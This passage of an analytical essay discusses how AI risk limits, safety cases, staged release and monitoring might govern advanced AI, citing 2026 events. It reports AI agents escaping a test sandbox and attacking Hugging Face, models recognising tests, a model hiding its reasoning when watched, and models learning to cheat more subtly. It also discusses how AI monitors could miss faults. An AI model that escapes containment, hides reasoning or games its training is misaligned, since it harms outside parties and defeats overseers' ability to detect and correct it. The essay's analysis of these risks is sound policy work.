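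There are also arguments for a looser limit. An extinction risk of 1 in a million per year would give each person a risk at HSE's broadly acceptable level, although it is 800,000 times the limit in the table. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the total natural risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or around 1 in a million per year. A strict limit could also increase the danger if it kept out an AI system that would have prevented a pandemic or a war. HSE intended its limits for individuals and for large accidents to work together, but they differ by a factor of almost a million when applied to a danger that threatens everyone at once. A developer therefore can't simply use a figure from the chemical industry.

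### Tracing the path to harm

A developer can justify a particular level of risk by modelling how an AI system might lead to harm. Touzet and colleagues divide this work into laying out the steps from hazard to harm and estimating the probability and severity of each path. They insist on doing both together, because a probability without a scenario leaves out other paths to harm, and people need probabilities to weigh harms against benefits.

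In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into small companies and lock their files for ransom. They get into 10% of the companies, reach the important files in 20% of those, and receive payment from a quarter of the companies whose files they lock. Each success costs the victim £100,000. An AI model then makes attempts cheaper and break-ins easier:

- Without the model: 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 5 successes, costing £500,000
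- With the model: 3,000 × 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.25 ≈ 34 successes, costing £3.4 million

The marginal risk is about £2.9 million a year. The developer might estimate the two middle probabilities by testing the model in a simulated company network. But no laboratory test shows whether criminals would make 3,000 attempts or only 1,500, and the lower number would halve the losses. Companies may also use AI to improve their defences. If the companies that are easiest to enter also have the least protected files, multiplying the average probabilities underestimates the risk.

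Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have built nine models of cyberattacks in roughly this way, using performance on tests in place of some of the unknown probabilities. Loss of control over an AI system has no relevant history, so analysts have to rely on expert judgement. Harold Lewis advised nuclear risk analysts to trace the sequences of events and fix the weak points, but not to trust the total risk estimate, and his advice probably applies here too.

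Touzet and colleagues still want regulators to use the totals. In one arrangement they describe, developers would build the models, independent experts would check them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They also studied five industries and concluded that each combines probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Engineers can't yet give such guarantees for large AI models, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems that could be proven safe. This is a sensible long-term aim, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to decide about a model this year.

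### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release. It uses "safe enough" to mean not posing an unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore depends on an accepted risk level and cannot replace one.

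Most safety cases for AI make one or more of three arguments: that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it even if it were able, and that it is unlikely to try. The first is the easiest to test, but it becomes less plausible as models improve.

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea of safety cases to training by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards it for success. OpenAI argued that developers of the most advanced models should need structured safety documents before continuing any such training. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

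According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposed precautions include not rewarding a model for cheating, checking whether it recognises that someone is testing it, and storing records of its actions where nobody can edit them. A monitoring system should alert a member of staff and automatically pause training before harm occurs. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to stop the training. The managers responsible for the training should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

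Giving several people a veto is a safeguard because a manager who wants to continue has to persuade all the others. But they all work for the same company and share an interest in finishing the model, which could lead to a common-cause failure in which none of them uses the veto. The proposal would be stronger if someone outside the company also had a veto.

In March 2026, before these guidelines appeared, Feakins and colleagues objected that most research on AI safety cases concentrated on whether to release a finished model. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until the system is taken out of service. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, and tests on the finished engine are only part of the evidence. A developer who merely tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has a much weaker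 case.

They also found gaps in the reasoning. In one published example, the developer claims that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cites evidence, such as poor results on a hacking test, but does not explain why that evidence means the system could not help with a real attack. Without such explanations, a safety case can become what engineers call *paper safety*, a document that confirms a decision the company has already made.

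OpenAI's guidelines address part of this criticism because they apply before a model is finished, but they do not cover release. Feakins and colleagues also object to making a separate safety case for each stage, because choices made in training affect what happens later. By November, OpenAI required a safety review at each stage and said it had introduced safety cases, but separate reviews do not by themselves make one continuous argument across the stages.

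The remedy Feakins and colleagues propose is also limited, because a record of careful decisions is weaker evidence of safety for AI than for engines. An engine designer usually knows which change to a blade will make it less likely to crack, but an AI developer often doesn't know which change in training will prevent a particular behaviour. Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology, because such cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create false confidence. Even so, a written argument lets critics say exactly which step they reject, which is difficult with a bare statement that the risk is low.

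### Discipline or false precision

Supporters of numerical limits argue that a company without one still accepts some level of risk, but leaves it implicit in its choice of safeguards. Stelling and colleagues say that an explicit tolerance lets outsiders examine that level and notice if the company later accepts more risk. A company would have to explain raising its limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, whereas hardly anyone would notice if it changed a verbal limit from "severe" to "very severe".

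Opponents reply that the estimates are too poor to compare with any limit. NASA's managers gave a precise figure for the Shuttle's risk, but this did not make the Shuttle safer. A single figure can hide doubts about the data and the many ways harm could occur. People under pressure can also adjust an estimate until it meets the limit.

This objection is strong against risk estimates but much weaker against stating a tolerance, because how much risk to accept is a choice and does not need data in the way an estimate does. A developer can say it would accept a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing 1,000 deaths and admit it does not know whether its model meets this limit. Readers could then ask how the developer justifies proceeding, and whether the people at risk agree with the limit.

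A risk limit that nobody can check has little practical effect without a rule for handling uncertainty. The rule might require the top of the estimated range, rather than the middle, to fall below the limit. For the worst disasters, the top of the range will nearly always exceed any defensible limit, so the rule would forbid nearly every advanced model. In those cases it makes more sense to use measurable figures, such as how often a safeguard fails, along with firm restrictions on what the model can access.

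### Who should set the level

AI companies know their models best and can change their risk thresholds within days. But they profit from releasing models, while most people who might be harmed are not shareholders and many are not customers. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration decides how often catastrophic failures may occur, and manufacturers must show that their aircraft comply. This division of labour would suit AI too, because companies have the technical knowledge to estimate risks, but that knowledge does not give them a special right to decide how much danger other people should accept.

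OpenAI accepts part of this argument. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed limits on AI capability and said society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but left open what role governments should play. OpenAI also warns that policymakers are running out of time to establish lasting safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body for early 2027, according to thezvi. Common standards would make it harder for each company to excuse itself by pointing to the others. But if the companies alone choose the standards, they may agree on ones that suit them all.

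Few regulators have enough specialists to challenge a developer's estimates, and a legislature can take years to change a limit that a new model has made obsolete. Legislators could instead decide which harms matter and how much risk is tolerable, and let a regulator update the tests. Some researchers suggest that panels of citizens and other affected groups could advise legislators on those decisions. The resulting limits would not bind a developer in another country, even if its model could harm the people they were meant to protect.

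## Trial and observation in the development and release of advanced AI

Because nobody can reliably calculate the risk of an advanced AI model, developers depend heavily on trials. They test a model, let a limited group use it, watch what happens, and widen access if nothing serious goes wrong. As with other technologies, this works only if the trial limits the harm, errors show up quickly, and the lessons apply to the next system. AI adds another difficulty because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

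### Staged release and iterative deployment

In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use its language model GPT-2 to mass-produce false news, so it chose a *staged release*. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Developers now usually limit access instead of size, giving a model first to testers, then to some customers, and finally to everyone. *Iterative deployment* extends this approach to a series of models. A company releases each generation, studies how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next.

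OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have defended broad release by comparing AI with cars. The *Los Angeles Times* article "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public" (2026) quotes their argument that better roads, seat belts and traffic laws made driving safe enough for widespread use without stopping people from driving. The comparison is reasonable for many uses of a chatbot. But a car crash kills only a few people at a time, so society could survive many crashes while it learned to make driving safer.

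An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows iterative deployment working. The new version flattered users and praised their bad ideas. OpenAI's tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, although the model seemed slightly off to some expert testers. The company had no specific test for flattery. Users complained, and three days after the release OpenAI began restoring the previous version. It then began testing for flattery.

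A fault that nobody had listed appeared in use, and the company could undo the change quickly. But the small trial had missed the fault, and the release that exposed it was widespread, since hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week.

### What 10,000 good sessions prove

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test sessions without a serious failure. By the rule of three, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 sessions in 10,000 would fail. If the public then starts ten million sessions a day, the test result still allows:

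- 10,000,000 × 3 ÷ 10,000 = 3,000 failures a day

The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. To be equally confident of no more than one failure a day, the developer would need to run 30 million sessions without a failure.

A staged release can provide some of those sessions. If the developer first gives the model to 1% of its users, they start 100,000 sessions a day:

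| Sessions without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at full release |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (testing) | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 (one day at 1%) | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 3 million (30 days at 1%) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

If the model really failed 3 times in 10,000, the 1% release would cause about 30 failures on its first day instead of 3,000. If staff then took half an hour to withdraw the model, a full release would cause about 60 more failures, but the 1% release would probably cause one or none.

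These figures hold only if someone notices every failure. If monitoring catches only one in ten, the original test allows 30,000 failures a day. The figures also don't account for severity. A company might accept 3,000 rude answers a day but not a single answer that helps someone make a biological weapon.

The test sessions must also resemble real ones. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), the host of an AI podcast reports that researchers found OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests at random, only 5,000 of the 10,000 sessions count, and the limit rises to 6,000 failures a day. If it recognises exactly the tests that offer a chance to do serious harm, the developer learns nothing about how it would behave given a real chance.

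### The July incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. A group of *agents*, copies of the models that carried out tasks on their own, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in its August investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The attack lasted more than two days, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

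The trial spread beyond its intended boundary. Like the planners of the Castle Bravo bomb test, OpenAI had set that boundary based on what it expected from the thing it was testing. This problem is severe in a hacking test because the skills being tested are the same ones the model would use to escape. The better the model performs, the less the developer can rely on software barriers to contain it.

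Feedback was slow too. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI, which was running the trial, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring. When it replayed the records of the July incident through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay favored the system, because the engineers knew what had happened when they improved it. An incident in September was a fairer test. A model in training reached the internet, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff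 member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. One success does not show how many incidents the system misses, but a delay of minutes instead of days is a large improvement.

Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report, says that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed such incidents to the public weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosure and promised to lean towards openness even when unsure whether an incident mattered.

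California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company endangered the public, that the July attack was foreseeable, and that it was one of at least 80 incidents. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that it had published its own report and an independent one, warned the organisations affected, and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that every major AI company had found the same problem.

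The count of 80 incidents may reflect carelessness, or it may reflect a thorough search for small failures, like that of a careful airline. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing how many trials OpenAI ran, how serious each incident was, and whether the rate was falling.

### Pauses, restarts and a shelved model

After the July attack, OpenAI paused research in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards. It restarted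 the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

The incident on 20 September led to another pause, this time in the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (in Russian).

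OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This is the best example from 2026 of a trial that worked, because the company found the model's faults in internal tests and acted on them before the public had access to it.

Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had prompted it to do so. The delay was meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση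 μοντέλων* (2026).

These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition prevents companies from stopping, but weaker evidence that companies will stop at the right time. Both of OpenAI's main pauses came after models had escaped, and each company decided for itself when it had done enough to restart. The plan for the invented soil bacterium set the conditions for expansion before the trial began. OpenAI said in August that it wanted "more evidence of alignment", so outsiders cannot check whether it got enough.

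### OpenAI's process since November

The process that OpenAI described on 18 November uses different protections for research, internal use and public release. In research, the company relies mainly on containment, and the training environments for its most advanced models have no live internet connection. During internal use, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, internal messages and the company's code, so safety depends more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring, as IT之家 explains. At public release, protection against misuse becomes more important because so many people can use the model.

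The second stage reaches fewer people than the third but can carry different risks, because a model that can change the company's software might do harm that a public chatbot could not. A developer therefore has to limit a model's access as well as the number of its users.

OpenAI can now end a research job's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop it. A system called Control Room gives every research job an identity, and the model needs Control Room's permission to keep producing output. The system is fail-safe, because the models it covers cannot run if it breaks down. In late November The Insider reported that Control Room covered research on the most advanced models and would reach the rest within days.

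The rules for staff similarly favor stopping when in doubt. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary and nobody can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, staff are expected to pause the activity. In August the company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, which is substantial but hardly prohibitive.

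The system that monitors a model during training is also an AI model. No team of people could read everything that thousands of agents do, so some automation is unavoidable. But if both models have learned similar behavior from similar data, the monitor may miss the other's mistakes, which could become a common-cause failure. People can plant faults to measure how often the monitor misses them, but this tests only the kinds of faults they thought of.

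### Do the lessons carry over?

The lessons OpenAI learned about monitoring in July seem to have helped it monitor a different training run in September. Lessons about barriers, alerts and stopping should usually transfer, because they concern the equipment around a model. Lessons about how a particular model behaves are less dependable. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, proved less honest than the model it was meant to succeed.

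New abilities make the problem harder. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki describes progress in terms of *perplexity*, whose logarithm is the loss that scaling laws forecast. On the company's own test, this logarithm was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model. Despite this seemingly modest gain, the company's models suddenly began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76.

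Pachocki says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. He expects further transformative abilities to appear between levels 0.68 and 0.70, and admits that "we may not be testing for them today". He also expects models to recognise tests more often and the main methods of checking their alignment to work less well. Trials would then become less informative as models became more capable of harm.

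Correcting a fault in an AI model can also hide it. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a standard method of training models on human feedback, makes this point in a lecture series, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). When developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that the training worked or that the cheating became harder to see. Engineers who strengthened the Comet's windows did not face this problem, because strengthening the metal did not make its cracks harder to detect.

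Developers can reduce the ambiguity by keeping some checks out of training, so that the model gets no reward for passing them, and by watching real use, where there are fewer signs of a test. Neither method removes the ambiguity completely. Rodriguez reports that Astra wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of ChatGPT, but it cannot recall published or stolen weights, or leaked data. InfoCom cites a TechCrunch report that one of OpenAI's incidents exposed users' images. Even a model under the company's control may become hard to withdraw once people depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company gave paying customers access again within days.

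### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. People should therefore have time to notice harm and respond. They would strengthen defences where harm occurs. For example, a model asked to write an email may be unable to tell whether it is for advertising or fraud, but an email provider can filter fraudulent messages whoever wrote them.

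They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies because this would make society depend on a small number of barriers and reduce the variety of people working on defences. Wildavsky feared similar effects when regulators protect against every conceivable danger. They see claims of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI as speculative and prefer policies that are useful whether or not those claims are right.

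This argument is persuasive for fraud, biased decisions and most ordinary hacking. But in the July incident, the agents caused harm from inside a laboratory before any other organisation had adopted the models, so slow adoption gave no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the attack was on computer systems, which better security can protect, and that society recovered from it. Their argument is weaker for harm that society might be unable to recover from.

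### The trial that nobody can repeat

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, think advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can test their safety methods only on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity. Those methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so, because if they fail, nobody will be left to correct them. They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe thoroughly on the ground, but many have failed because conditions after launch were different and no one could reach them for repairs. Yudkowsky and Soares want countries to agree to stop building more powerful systems.

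Their argument can hold even if developers learn from weaker models, provided the lessons fall short when they matter most. This is plausible, given that models recognise some tests and their cheating becomes more subtle. But the book states its case with much more confidence than this evidence supports. It remains unclear whether a system would become uncontrollable abruptly, or only after many failed attempts that gave people a chance to act.

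Either side can cite the July attack. Christiano thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. If so, it was a precursor that people could learn from while the harm was bearable. He still puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and thinks they should probably slow down now. Christiano sits on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, but spoke only for himself.

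### Slowing down and setting limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development enough for safety work to keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He considers a complete halt impractical, partly because authoritarian countries might continue, and undesirable, because AI has great benefits.

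On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks of training and internal use, as well as release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models.
3. Independent evaluators would have the same sort of access as employees.
4. A new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop its successors.
5. The government could block training or use if a model's abilities exceeded certain limits without matching progress in safeguards.

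In Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. Either rule limits how often models can improve their successors but not how large each improvement is, so it would need the fifth principle as well.

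Critics object to the proposal on different grounds. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is unsure that slowing down would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, its staff members Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that any rule should target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and delay the use of existing AI as little as possible.

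The think tank's condition is a good way to keep caution from depriving people of too many benefits. Those benefits come from AI that people could use now or soon, and a rule about training more powerful models need not take existing ones away.

Hours after Amodei's proposal, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. To pass each threshold, they would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, starting with people's ability to still monitor the model.

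OpenAI had considered similar ideas before. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said that people could not simply react to a technology that might threaten humanity's existence, and raised the possibility of limiting how much AI abilities could grow each year. The new proposal resembles the staged relaxation of the rules on recombinant DNA. But biologists tested one weakened strain for years while its abilities stayed much the same, whereas AI developers would be judging a new system each time, using methods they expect to become less reliable.

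OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity alone would be a poor basis for them because it leaves out much of what developers do after the first phase of training. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although almost three years of progress separated them. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and the difficulty of comparing companies that use different data. The figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

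The proposal is also incomplete. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that it does not specify what safety milestone developers must meet to pass the first limit, how to measure that milestone, or who would check it. If developers can raise a limit on their own judgement, they may do so when keeping to it becomes expensive.

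These positions overlap more than their supporters' arguments suggest. A government could improve defences against hacking, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and also slow the training of models that are good at it. The main disagreement is over how much people can learn about future models from trials on today's. Slowing development yields useful knowledge if they can learn a lot, but if they can learn little about the decisive case, it only postpones the danger, and limits would have to stop development before that case arises.

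### What policy can require

Kolt and colleagues propose three principles for governing AI as a complex system. Governments should be able to intervene early and on a large scale, adapt their rules as conditions change, and use risk thresholds suited to complex systems. The case for strong intervention may weaken with time. Closing a border can stop an epidemic when few people are infected, but it does much less once the disease has spread, even though doctors then know more. This is Collingridge's dilemma with the emphasis on acting early. That emphasis makes sense for harms that spread quickly, but governments can wait for evidence about slower ones.

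A regulator could intervene early without imposing a ban, by requiring developers to keep trials within limits that hold even if the developer has misjudged the model. For a hacking test, this could mean no physical connection to outside networks, no real passwords, a fixed running time and a small number of agents. A test with ten agents may not show how a thousand will cooperate, so a developer would have to increase the number in steps, writing down the conditions for each step beforehand.

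People can learn from a trial only if they hear about the results, so companies also need to report incidents, including those that harm nobody. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Its definition concentrates on deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, and could leave out smaller escapes that other developers would learn from. In aviation, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An AI scheme could protect prompt reports in a similar way, while leaving companies liable for the harm itself. Without that protection, companies may respond to lawsuits like California's by writing less down. Reports should also give the number of trials, so that regulators can calculate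 how often incidents occur.

Independent assessors can check what companies leave out. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. The four organisations can have access to unfinished models, source code, data and staff.

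This is much better than testing only the finished product, particularly if models can recognise such tests. But having access does not give testers the authority to stop a release. According to Rodriguez, outside testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Testers can also cause problems themselves. ITPro has reported that configuration mistakes at one testing firm led to incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If every company hires the same few testers, a mistake by one tester can affect all of the companies.

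Someone outside the management should therefore be able to stop a trial. OpenAI's foundation has a safety committee with the power to halt releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company's structure, cites court testimony by the committee's chairman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. This is some evidence that the committee is more than a formality. But it belongs to the same organisation, whereas Amodei proposes giving the government the power to block models. A public authority could misuse this power or delay useful systems by being too cautious, so the law should specify what evidence justifies a stop, how soon somebody must review it, and what the company must show to restart.

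The rules also need a timetable for revision. OpenAI formally reviews its Frontier Governance Framework at least every 12 months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, but a year is a long time in this industry. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. A review date works better when certain events also trigger an earlier review, such as an escape or a model reaching a new capability threshold.

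Kolt and colleagues found that the main AI frameworks in the United States, China and the European Union had ways to change, but did not specify what information should prompt a change. The researchers partly defend this vagueness because detailed rules cannot anticipate every event in a complex system. Legislators could keep that flexibility by specifying what triggers a review but not its outcome. They would also need to protect the rules from abrupt reversal. In January 2025, for example, President Trump revoked the previous American executive order on AI, 15 months after it was issued.

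American AI legislation is uncertain because Trump opposes binding limits. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin sees signs of large majorities in the Congress that meets in January for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and emergency stops. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so a bill they all supported could still need up to 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.
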